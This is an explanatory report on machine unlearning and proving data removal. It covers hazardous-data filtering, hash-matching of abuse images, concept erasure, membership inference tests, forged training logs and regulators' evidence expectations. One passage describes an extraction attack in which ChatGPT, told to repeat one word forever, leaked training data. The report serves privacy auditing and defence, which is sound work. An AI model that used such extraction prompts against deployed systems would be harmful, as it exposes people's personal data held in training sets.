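Filtering training data may reduce cybersecurity risks less than biological ones, because breaking into software depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer would filter out. Facts about particular pathogens are harder to infer from the rest of the training data.

The filter's classifier learns to recognise hazardous text from samples that people have labelled, so somebody has to collect and store those samples. Li and colleagues avoided labelling for their cybersecurity set by giving a language model written instructions instead. But that model could recognise detailed attack instructions only because it had learned about the subject from its own training data.

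A filter still has one advantage over a forget set, because an outside body with permission to hold the samples can train the filter's classifier and give developers only the finished program. The hazardous samples then stay in one place, although the body has to keep them as long as it needs to check and update the filter.

Filters also make mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the passages that GPT-4o-mini selected from public text did the most damage to general ability in the biology tests, probably because many of them contained ordinary science. Such mistakes matter less when the developer is filtering training data, because the model doesn't see those passages and isn't trained to do badly on them. Hazardous passages that the filter misses are a bigger problem, because a developer who discovers them after training must retrain or unlearn. Filtering also doesn't help with models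 that already exist.

### Abuse images and hash lists

A developer can't weigh the benefit of keeping a forget set against the risk when the set contains child sexual abuse material. The Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in the UK, including images made with AI. US law also bans possession of images of real children. The two countries differ more on entirely artificial images. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) argues that a US ruling on AI-generated images would not hold in Britain. That difference doesn't help a developer whose training data contains photographs of real victims.

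Developers have faced this problem with LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. They used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 links to suspected abuse images, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

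LAION found those links by comparing its dataset with child protection organisations' lists of hashes, which are short codes calculated from known images. A developer calculates the hash of each file in its dataset and deletes any file whose hash is on the list, without having to look at the image or obtain a copy from anyone. Some kinds of hash still match after someone has resized or compressed the image.

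The organisation that makes the list does keep the images, or has access to them. The Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database, for example, holds millions of files from police investigations. *Image Intercept* describes a hash-matching tool that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers to smaller companies. One authorised body can therefore hold the illegal material instead of thousands of companies.

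A hash list finds only images that someone has already identified. The Home Office says that its border scans, which use the same principle, will miss abuse images that aren't yet in the database. A classifier might catch new ones, but only an organisation that may lawfully hold examples can train it.

Hashes are enough for filtering and retraining, because the developer only needs to know which files to leave out, but gradient ascent needs the pixels. The clean-up of LAION-5B did not change models that developers had already trained on the old version. Those developers would have to retrain on the cleaned dataset to remove the images' influence, or find a method that works without the images.

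### Removing a concept without pictures

One family of methods removes a concept from an image generator using only its name. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, describes a well-known example. An image generator of this type starts with random noise and repeatedly predicts which part of it to remove, guided by the user's words. If the developer runs it once with the name of a concept and once without, the difference between the predictions shows how the concept affects the image. The developer then trains a copy of the model to do the opposite when it receives that name:

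new prediction = prediction without the name − η × (prediction with the name − prediction without it)

The number η sets the strength. If η is 1 and the original model predicts 0.2 for a pixel without the name and 0.5 with it, the copy learns to predict 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Gandikota and colleagues used this method to suppress artistic styles, objects and nudity.

The developer doesn't have to collect any pictures, but the original model in a sense supplies them. During training, the method starts generating images of the concept and stops partway to compare predictions. If the concept is illegal, the developer would be starting to generate illegal images and would need legal advice before running the first step. The developer could instead remove a related lawful concept, such as nudity in general, and accept that the model will also lose legitimate uses, for instance in medicine or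 art.

Removing known abuse images from the training data does not guarantee that a model can't produce new ones, because image generators can combine things they learned from separate pictures. To find out whether a model can still produce such images, someone has to try to generate one, which creates an abuse image if the attempt succeeds.

### Permission to test

British developers couldn't lawfully run such tests under the old rules, according to *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) by CARE, a Christian campaign group. In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for authorised testers. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister, explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence covers AI models that might produce abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who haven't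 consented.

The defence became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley. Only organisations that a minister permits by regulation may start testing, and Parliament has to approve the regulations in draft.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool, including an AI model, designed to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. These sections were not yet in force in August 2026. The Home Office says that they target offenders who adapt models for this purpose and won't criminalise ordinary AI developers. A website that discovers such a model among its users' uploads has to remove it promptly to stay within its exemption, so it couldn't keep the model to try unlearning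 on it.

The Home Office says the testing permission lets organisations possess these image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do. It doesn't mention holding abuse images so that a model can unlearn them. A company might argue that unlearning prevents crime, which is a defence to the new offence. But the company would have to prove its purpose in court, and the defence concerns possession of the generator, so it would need a separate legal basis for holding the images.

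As of 2025, US federal law had no general defence for testing AI models in this way. Someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images can escape liability by promptly destroying them or reporting them to the police, provided they show them to nobody else. This protects people who come across an image by accident, but a forget set of even a few dozen images would be too large to qualify.

US law requires online services that find child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house and, since 2024, to preserve what they reported for a year. They may keep it longer to help reduce the sexual exploitation of children online. Congress wrote the rule to preserve evidence for investigators and did not address using the images to change a model, although a company might claim that unlearning helps reduce exploitation.

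## Testing and proving removal, and what regulators take as evidence

A company that has unlearned a person's record still has to show that the unlearning worked, and most tests need the record. The company therefore has a reason to keep the data after unlearning. Because researchers keep publishing new attacks, a company that wanted to try each one on the record could never delete it.

### Membership inference

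To estimate whether a record was in the training data, most membership inference tests use the loss, which tends to be lower on records that the model has trained on. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The tester takes some records that were in the training data (members) and some similar ones that weren't.
2. The tester calculates the model's loss on each record.
3. Every record with a loss below a chosen threshold gets the label "member".
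4. The tester counts how many members got the label (the true positive rate) and how many non-members got it by mistake (the false positive rate).

Suppose the tester has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Members labelled "member" | Non-members labelled "member" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 60% |
| 0.01 | 50 (5%) | 1 (0.1%) | 52.5% |

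With the stricter threshold, 50 of the 51 people the attack picks out were in the training data. If the company reports only accuracy, the attack still looks harmless, because its accuracy is close to the 50% that guessing would score. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends that testers report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

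The EDPB takes a similar view in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). An attack can succeed against a single person, but only if the attacker can tell which result to trust. In one of the draft's examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell whose it is, and the EDPB doesn't count the attack as effective.

Unlearning can be tested by checking whether a membership inference attack can tell forgotten records from ones the model has never seen. Guy and Boonthum-Denecke ran this test on CIFAR-10 in *Forgetting by Design* (2026). Their attack was right 57.6% of the time before unlearning, and 57.0%, 57.3% and 57.8% of the time after they unlearned 10%, 20% and 40% of the training images.

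They conclude that unlearning weakens the memory of the images without erasing it, but these scores show hardly any weakening. If the smallest test compared 5,000 forgotten images with 5,000 new ones, chance alone would typically move the score by about half a point. The study also had no model retrained without the forgotten images, so it could not confirm that the attack scores 50% on such a model, a check that the attack used to test RELOAD failed.

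A score for thousands of images is also weak evidence about one woman, since the model's loss on her record may be low only because she is a typical patient. Testing her record individually requires training extra models, called shadow models, with and without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024) that attacks tailored this way to individual records expose failures that group tests miss.

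Suppose the tester trains 100 models on everyone's data and unlearns her record from each, then trains another 100 without it. Her loss is below 0.3 in 40 of the unlearned models and in one of the retrained ones. If δ is negligible, a ratio of 40 means ε is at least 3.7. But counts from 100 models are uncertain, and after allowing for chance, the result only shows that ε is at least about 1.7. That would still refute a certificate that promised an ε of 1. No such test can confirm a certificate, because another attack might find a larger difference.

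The test needs her record, plus either the retain set or similar data to train the shadow models. It also needs 200 training runs, which would cost about $14.6 million for a language model with 7 billion weights, at the earlier estimate of $73,000 a run.

### Extraction and regurgitation

Other tests try to get the data itself out of the model. In a regurgitation test, the tester gives a language model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. In attribute inference, the tester knows part of a record and tries values for the missing part. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who knows someone's age, sex and postcode but not their income. The model's answer is moderately confident when the attacker enters €20,000 and very confident when the attacker enters €80,000, which suggests that €80,000 was in the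 training data.

A model can give a correct answer about someone without having memorised their data. It may infer that a man from a rich district earns €80,000 without having seen his record, or a chatbot may have looked him up on the web. The CNIL therefore wants companies to distinguish between what the model has memorised, what it infers from other people's data, and what the surrounding system adds.

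The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation offer a way to test whether an inference about a person depends on their record. The tester tries to make the inference from two versions of the output, one produced with the record and one without. If only the first version supports the inference, it depends on the record. For a model, this amounts to comparing it with one retrained without the record. If both models give a woman a 70% risk of diabetes, for example, the prediction comes from what they learned about people like her.

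The EDPB also says that if the original dataset no longer exists, the organisation can show that someone could have drawn the inference from general knowledge or from information about the wider population. This passage concerns whether data is anonymous, not whether a company has complied with an erasure request. Still, it shows that the EDPB doesn't expect organisations to keep a dataset just to repeat the comparison.

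If a tester extracts the woman's blood pressure from a model that couldn't have guessed it, the model still contains her data. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the data is gone, because a better attack may succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. ChatGPT rarely repeated its training data in ordinary use, so a company that tested only ordinary prompts would have found almost nothing. But when the team told it to repeat one word forever, it eventually began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of that data.

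If testers use the same chat window as the public, a filter can also make it look as if a model has lost data it still holds, as ECO did on the TOFU benchmark. The European Data Protection Board said in its 2024 opinion that an assessment of whether a model is anonymous should also consider direct access to the model.

### Why the weights can't prove removal

An auditor can't confirm removal by examining the weights instead, because different datasets can produce the same model. In the example of the five ages, training on all five gives a mean of 40, and training on only 30 and 50 also gives 40. A company asked to remove the 60-year-old could leave its model unchanged and claim it had retrained on those two people.

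*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) extended this to records of the training itself. Suppose the weight is 40 and the company trains on a batch containing the ages 20 and 60. Their gradients, 40 and −40, cancel, so the weight stays at 40. The gradients for 30 and 50 are 20 and −20, which also cancel. The company can therefore replace the first batch with the second in its log, and anyone who repeats the calculation will still get 40.

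For a neural network, the company has to search for a substitute batch whose gradient is close to the real batch's. Thudi and colleagues did this for small image classifiers and produced logs that left out a chosen record but led to almost the same weights. They conclude that a company can't prove removal with a model or a log, and can only show that it ran a particular algorithm under conditions that let an outsider check.

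In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) derived conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same update. Every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions, including ones that would have counted as forgeable under the earlier approach. An auditor who demands an exact match can therefore catch forgeries that only come close, but only if repeating the run gives identical numbers. Different chips and software often round differently, so the company would need to control both.

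Verification by users can fail too. In one scheme, some users mark their data with a hidden pattern that makes the model respond unusually, then ask for erasure and check whether the response disappears. In another, the company supplies a record of its unlearning that a verifier can reproduce. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two procedures that pass both kinds of check and still preserve information from the data the company claims to have removed.

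It is also hard for people to prove that a company did use their data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), by Zhang, Das and colleagues, explains why membership inference tests fall short. To convince a court, a writer would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for a model that never used her book. She would need to run it on such a model, and only the developer could train one. Testing the existing model on books published after its training doesn't solve this, because those books may differ from hers in style or subject.

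Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence that a model was trained on particular data. One is extraction of a long passage that the model couldn't plausibly have produced by chance. The other is a planted record with a random element. For example, if a writer picks one of a million codes at random and publishes it with her book, a model that wasn't trained on it has a one in a million chance of ranking her code above all the others. She therefore knows the false positive rate without training any models.

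### Proving what the company did

If the final model can't prove removal, the company can try to provide evidence about the process that produced it. The available methods vary in cost and in what someone has to keep:

| Method | Cost | What someone has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Training log that an auditor partly repeats | 2.8 terabytes for 100 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights; repeating 1% of the steps takes about 1% of the original computation | The retain set, the checkpoints and the order of the data |
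| Cryptographic commitment | 32 bytes per record | The hashes, and the random value used for each |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | About 15 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million weights | The training data until the proof is finished, then only the proof and the commitment |
| Secure hardware | Under 7% extra time for most language-model queries | The training data until the run ends, then a signed statement |

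The first two costs are simple calculations, and the last two come from experiments.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the training log. The auditor picks some steps, loads the checkpoint saved before each one, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the company retrained without the woman's record, the log doesn't need to contain it, so the company can delete it before the audit. The auditor still needs the other people's records used in the repeated steps. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that such logs can still be faked.

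A commitment fixes the list of training records so that the company can't change it later without being caught. The company hashes each record and combines the hashes into a single short code, which it publishes before training. If it sorts the hashes before combining them, it can prove that a particular hash is missing by showing the two that would be on either side of it. For the health app's 500,000 records, that proof would be about 1.2 kilobytes.

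A hash of simple data, such as an age, isn't anonymous, because anyone can hash every possible age and look for a match. The company therefore adds a long random value to each record before hashing it, and should destroy the woman's random value when it erases her data. If she keeps a copy of her record and its random value, she can check later lists for it. But a hash matches only an identical record, so the company could change one digit of her blood pressure and train on the altered version. Publishing a list also doesn't show that the company trained its model on it.

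A zero-knowledge proof can make that connection, because it lets a verifier check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the data. The company can use one to prove that running a certain training program on the committed records produced the committed weights. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents a scheme of this kind in which a user receives proof that her record is no longer in the model's training set.

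Zero-knowledge proofs of training still take far too long to generate for large models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image network on a batch of 16 images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass would take about 33 days at that rate, and training usually takes many passes. Checking the finished proof took 0.13 seconds. Once the proof exists, the company can delete the training data and still show how it trained the model, which no attack test allows.

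Secure hardware adds much less computing overhead. The processor runs the training program in a protected area and signs a statement of which program and data it used. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a 7% overhead when running language models in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*. The overhead may be higher for training, especially across many chips that have to exchange data.

The verifier has to trust the chip maker and hope that nobody has broken the protection. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys used to sign such statements from current Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is an obstacle for outsiders but not for the company being audited, because it owns the server.

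All these methods can show that the company ran a particular program. If the program was retraining, that is good evidence of removal. If it was gradient ascent, the company has only proved that it used a method that often fails. A verifier also has to confirm that customers are using the model the proof covers, not an older one.

### What authorities ask for

Regulators' most detailed lists of evidence are for showing that a model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, rather than for individual erasure requests. A company that claims unlearning has removed all personal data from a model would need to provide the same evidence.

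In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB tells supervisory authorities to look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a company's tests. Its examples are tests for membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation, model inversion and reconstruction. Passing a test for a well-known attack is evidence only of resistance to that attack. The opinion also tells authorities to check whether the company built the model as planned, for example by reading code reviews and internal or external audits.

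Ideally, according to the opinion, the company's documents should include:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, and any advice from the data protection officer;
- the measures taken to make identification less likely, for each source of training data and at each stage of the model's life;
- the evidence that the model should resist attacks, such as the ratio of training data to weights;
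- reports saying who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results;
- what the company told people and the organisations using the model about the remaining risks.

The EDPB calls its list of possible evidence non-prescriptive, and having or lacking any one item doesn't settle whether a model is anonymous. But if an authority can't confirm from the company's documentation and other evidence that it took effective measures to make the model anonymous, the authority may conclude that the company has breached the accountability principle.

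The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) says that a provider claiming anonymity will need results from attack tests in most cases. If the model itself isn't anonymous and the provider relies on a filter or other protection around it, the provider always needs these results. Warning signs of memorisation include rare or duplicated records, a large number of weights for the amount of data, and the use of personal data in fine-tuning. Their absence doesn't prove that the model has memorised nothing.

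The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. In its example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports, and simple prompts extract personal data from the public texts used in earlier training. The hospital can stop there if it treats the medical reports as equally easy to extract. Otherwise, it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. A company that assumes the worst case can therefore do less testing, but it has to protect the model as if it contained the data of everyone in the training set.

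For requests from individuals, the CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI set up a procedure for querying the model:

1. The company tells the person what extra information would help to identify her.
2. If it still has the training data, it looks for her there first. If not, it works out what kinds of data the model may have memorised from what it knows about the dataset.
3. It queries the model with carefully chosen prompts based on what she has supplied. It may also ask her for prompts that she thinks reveal her data.
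4. It gives her the results, including examples of outputs that contain her data. If it found nothing but can't rule out memorisation, it tells her so.

The CNIL says she may use her own copy of the training data in this procedure, for instance by asking the model to complete part of an article about her. The CNIL designed the procedure to find data in a model, but a company could repeat the same prompts after unlearning. This would be a weak test because it would cover only a few prompts, and it wouldn't work for a model that outputs only a diabetes score.

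Few companies have the expertise to run the harder tests. In June 2025 the CNIL and three partners started a project to build shared software for running these tests (CNIL, *PANAME*, 2025). The partners are France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise centre PEReN, and a research project led by the computing institute Inria. The group found that existing attack code was mostly written for scientific papers and that privacy tests had no standard.

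The project invited organisations to try the software from April 2026 and planned to publish it in the autumn. Applicants state on the form whether they could supply shadow models and, if not, what would stop them, such as a lack of computing power. The CNIL warns that the tests can count as processing personal data, so each participant needs a legal basis. It treats the trial as scientific research and says that participants may not base decisions about individuals on the results. A company therefore couldn't use its trial results to decide how to answer the woman's erasure request.

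The CNIL refers readers to Kris Shrishak's expert report, *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025), for the advantages and limits of unlearning. Germany's federal data protection authority requested the project behind it, but the EDPB says on its project page that the views are the author's and not necessarily the board's. A company can cite the report as technical advice, but not as proof that regulators accept a method.

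Other countries have published less on this. The ICO's AI guidance treats membership inference and model inversion as risks that UK organisations should assess, but doesn't set a pass mark. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission issued a voluntary framework for AI privacy risks in December 2024 and guidance on generative AI in August 2025. Neither document appears to specify what would prove that a model has unlearned someone's data.

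The official positions differ in force:

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Required by the GDPR | Being able to demonstrate compliance |
| Expected by the CNIL in most cases | Attack test results to support a claim that a model is anonymous |
| Recommended by the CNIL | The querying procedure, attacks of increasing difficulty, and regular checks that the analysis is still valid |
| Listed as relevant by the EDPB | Particular attacks, audits and documents |
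| Accepted in a decision as sufficient proof of unlearning | Nothing known |

No supervisory authority appears to have accepted an unlearning certificate as sufficient proof of erasure, or to have rejected one. The EDPB's lists are open enough to include a certificate as theoretical evidence, but commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and signed hardware statements don't appear by name in the EDPB's or the CNIL's lists. For now, a company would be unwise to rely on any of them alone.

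### Testing without keeping a copy

The recommendation to check regularly conflicts with deletion, because a company that has deleted a person's record can't use it to test the model against newer attacks. The CNIL wants providers to revisit their analysis as attacks improve, though a provider may escape liability for a later leak if its original analysis was sound and the new attack was unforeseeable. In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB also asks for regular verification of safeguards for sensitive data. Neither document tells companies to keep erased records for this purpose.

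The company could test the model before it deletes her record. It would unlearn the record, run every attack it can, save the scores and destroy the record, all within the deadline for answering her request. This gives direct evidence about her data without storing the record long-term. But it works only if the company still has the record when it finishes unlearning. A method such as RELOAD lets the company delete the record first, and keeping it for the test would give up that benefit. Saved scores also can't show how the model would respond to a new attack.

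The woman could also lend back her copy for each test, as she could for the unlearning run, provided she got one before the company deleted her data. The company could digitally sign the file when handing it over, to prevent disputes about whether she has changed it. She would need the data in the form the model used, such as the exact numbers entered for her, because a summary of her medical history would give a different loss. This puts the work on her, and people who ask a company to forget them may not want to keep a file for its benefit.

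In a variation, the company would keep an encrypted copy and the woman would hold the only key. She could unlock the copy for a test or destroy the key to make it permanently unreadable. The EDPB warns that encryption is designed to be reversible, so the company would have to consider whether anyone could break the encryption. The copy would probably remain personal data as long as she had the key.

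A third-party custodian could hold the test copy instead. This protects the copy from a thief who breaks into the company's servers, but if many companies used the same custodian, its collection would become an attractive target. Using a custodian also doesn't take the data outside the GDPR. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, if the custodian works on the company's behalf and the data is personal for the company, it is personal for the custodian too. Someone also has to justify storing the data and set an end date. A custodian makes more sense for hazardous material, which an authorised body may already hold.

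An auditor can test removal without storing anyone's personal data by planting invented records. Before training, the auditor adds 200 invented patients to the health app's dataset, each with a random code. Later, the auditor asks the company to erase 100 of them but doesn't reveal that they are invented. If the unlearning works, those 100 codes should be no easier to recover from the model than codes that were never in the dataset. The other 100 should still be detectable, which confirms that the test can detect memorized records. Because the patients don't exist, the auditor can keep their records indefinitely and use them to test the model against every new attack.

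The result applies to the woman only if her record behaves like the invented ones. An unusual code may be easier to memorise than an ordinary blood pressure reading, which would make removing the codes a demanding test. But she may have a rare disease that leaves a stronger trace than any code. The auditor also has to keep the list of invented patients secret, because a company that had the list could erase those patients carefully and neglect everyone else. The invented records have to go in before training, so a company with an existing model can't use this method until it trains its next one.

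## What surveys, orders and court cases show about practice

In 2025, 32 supervisory authorities examined how organisations across Europe handle erasure requests and found that many still struggle to delete data from ordinary systems and backups. Regulators in the US and South Korea have ordered companies to destroy AI models built on unlawfully obtained data. A US court made OpenAI keep chats that its users had deleted. No regulator or court appears to have accepted unlearning in place of deletion in any of these cases.

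### The European survey

The authorities used a common questionnaire, and 764 controllers answered it. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 only gathered facts. In its report on the exercise, adopted in February 2026, the EDPB describes overall compliance as "average". Almost two thirds of the authorities gave that rating, and a few chose "high".

Each authority chose which controllers to contact, so these ratings don't describe European organisations in general. The Danish authority picked online casinos, the Estonian and Greek authorities picked shops with loyalty programmes, and the Austrian authority picked public administration. Public bodies gave 431 of the 764 answers, and large companies gave more than half of those from the private sector. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, so fewer than one in ten replied. The EDPB suggests that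 some didn't reply because they had no procedure for erasure requests or feared an investigation. The controllers that replied therefore probably handle requests better than the rest.

The law firm Reed Smith draws a broader conclusion in *EDPB report on the right to erasure* (2026), that "most organizations are doing just enough to get by", but the survey can't support a claim about most organisations. Even the individual ratings are hard to interpret. In the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), an annex to the main report, the Bulgarian authority rates compliance as high but also says that many respondents lack an adequate procedure. Of its 23 respondents, 17 reported rejecting no requests in 2024, but 14 reported receiving none.

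Requests were rare elsewhere too. Most of the controllers surveyed had received none in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. This weakens the argument for saving requests up and unlearning them in batches, since nine separate runs of RELOAD in a year would take only about as much compute as retraining once. A large online service could receive thousands of requests, but a company that receives nine a year would have difficulty justifying a three-month wait by the number of requests.

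According to an EDPB report, controllers tended to reject either hardly any requests or more than half. The authorities that carried out enforcement actions found the refusals justified overall. The EDPB also treats extremely high rejection rates as a possible sign of unreliable assessment and notes that some controllers couldn't say how many requests they had refused.

The EDPB's survey shows how controllers handle copies of personal data that are much easier to find than a person's influence on a model's weights. Trained AI models are not among the seven recurring problems the EDPB lists, so the survey can't show how many controllers have been asked to remove someone from a model, or how they responded.

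### Backups, masking and permission to wait

Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers left backups out of erasure requests by default, without giving a reason. Others deleted backup data in stages over a long period, and one authority said this made it hard to decide whether erasure had happened "without undue delay". Some controllers instead overwrote the person's details with random characters, which leaves the rest of the backup intact. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

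One controller's system comes close to what a company would need for unlearning. When a retention period ends, a tool moves everything the organisation holds about a person to a separate system that employees can't open, and that system permanently erases the data a month later. The EDPB calls this an "interesting solution" and lists something similar among its examples of good practice. But the tool acts at the end of a planned retention period, and nobody uses the data during the extra month. A company that ran gradient ascent on the woman's health record would be using it again after she had asked for its erasure.

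The EDPB also discusses two situations in which a controller can't erase data immediately. If the controller is still deciding whether to grant a request, it could restrict the processing in the meantime. If it has granted the request but needs time to carry it out technically, it could anonymise the data as a safeguard. The second suggestion is the closest the EDPB comes to addressing a technical delay, but it doesn't help much with unlearning. Gradient ascent needs the exact values that the model trained on, though not the woman's name. If those values are detailed enough to single her out, the record isn't anonymous.

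Many controllers offer anonymisation as a permanent alternative to deletion, often because they want to keep the data for statistics. Several authorities found that the controllers had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the record. Large companies sometimes used weaker methods than medium-sized ones.

This shortcut causes a particular problem when a company trains models. Suppose the health app replaces the woman's name with a number but leaves her age, postcode and blood pressure in the training set. The company may regard her request as complete, but retraining would not remove her data, because the same values would still be in the retain set.

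The penalties the EDPB describes are modest. Finland's authority fined a parking company €75,000, partly for failing to delete data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. Malta's authority ordered an insurer to erase the details of someone who had only asked for a quotation. Authorities often close complaints without a penalty because the controller deletes the data during the investigation. Ireland settled most of its cases amicably. None of the decisions in the report concerns a trained model.

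### What Irish supervision concentrates on

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the EU's supervision of them. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC engaged with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok about roughly 180 AI products and services, according to its *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

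The DPC's review, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Supervision is meant to influence a product before the company starts processing people's data. The review has chapters on the right to object and on data minimisation, but none on erasure or retention. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that transparency came up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions.

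Individual cases also emphasize what happens before training. Meta made its objection form easier to use and gave people more notice before it began training on public posts in May 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *Early Engagement with Firms on AI Training Can Lower Privacy Risks* (2025). LinkedIn reduced the personal data it planned to use, excluded users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information. The DPC gave LinkedIn five months to report on how well these measures worked, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025).

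Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* describes a smaller case about a chatbot run by the online marketplace Etsy. The DPC raised concerns about how long Etsy kept data, and the company responded by adding a reference to its retention periods. This gives users more information about how long Etsy keeps their data, but it doesn't by itself shorten that time.

On 4 December 2026, the DPC announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages collected through AI agents. The *DPC's statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) says that such training would violate the GDPR. The companies' decision also protects people who write to someone who uses an AI agent. They would probably not know that a company had used their messages, so they would have no reason to ask for erasure.

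If someone objects before training, the company has nothing to unlearn. But this doesn't help a person who misses the notice, or who first learns about the training when a chatbot mentions her.

The court case over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ended before the court had to decide what should happen to a model already trained on users' posts. Kelly and O'Shea explain that X turned on data sharing for AI training by default and only later added a way to opt out. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the Irish High Court to stop the processing. X agreed to stop using European users' public posts that it had collected between 7 May and 1 August that year, and the case ended in September when X made the commitment permanent. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

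### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used settlements to make companies delete models as well as data. Its best-known case concerns Everalbum, which offered a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but kept the photos indefinitely. It also used faces from users' photos to develop face-recognition technology.

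The 2021 settlement required the company to delete three things:

- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of users who had not expressly agreed to their creation;
- within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with biometric information from the app's users.

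Everalbum had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each deletion. The order did not require a membership inference test or any other technical evidence. That makes sense when the remedy is to destroy the whole model, because no version remains to test. But the FTC has to rely on the company to find every copy.

The deadlines would also have made unlearning harder. The company had to delete the photos of users who had left up to 60 days before it had to delete the models, so it couldn't have kept the photos until the second deadline to run gradient ascent. The order's definition of the affected models is an even bigger obstacle. A model that has unlearned someone's photos was still developed partly with them, since its weights started from a model that used them. Read literally, the order would let the company replace its models by retraining from scratch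 on other people's data, but not repair them by unlearning, even with a certificate.

Later FTC cases used similar remedies:

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the settlement required |
|---|---|---|
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its Kurbo app collected children's data without proper parental consent | Delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million |
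| Ring (2023) | Employees and contractors had improper access to customers' private videos | Delete data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and pay $5.8 million |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Its face-recognition system wrongly identified shoppers as likely thieves | Delete the images and any models derived from them, tell outside recipients to do the same, and stop using such systems for security for five years |

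Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own copies and, like Everalbum, had to confirm the deletion under oath. The requirement to contact outside recipients matters because a company can't itself destroy copies of a model that it has already given to others.

The case Amazon settled in 2023 over its Alexa voice assistant is closer to an ordinary erasure request. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings for years and, when parents asked it to delete them, sometimes kept the written transcripts. Amazon kept the recordings partly to improve speech recognition. It agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using voice data to create or improve its products once someone had asked to have that data deleted. But the settlement did not require Amazon to destroy the existing models behind Alexa, which had already learned from such recordings.

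This restriction could also affect unlearning. A company that uses a deleted recording to remove its influence from a model might defend the change as an improvement in privacy. That defence would be risky, because the settlement prohibits using the recording to improve a product.

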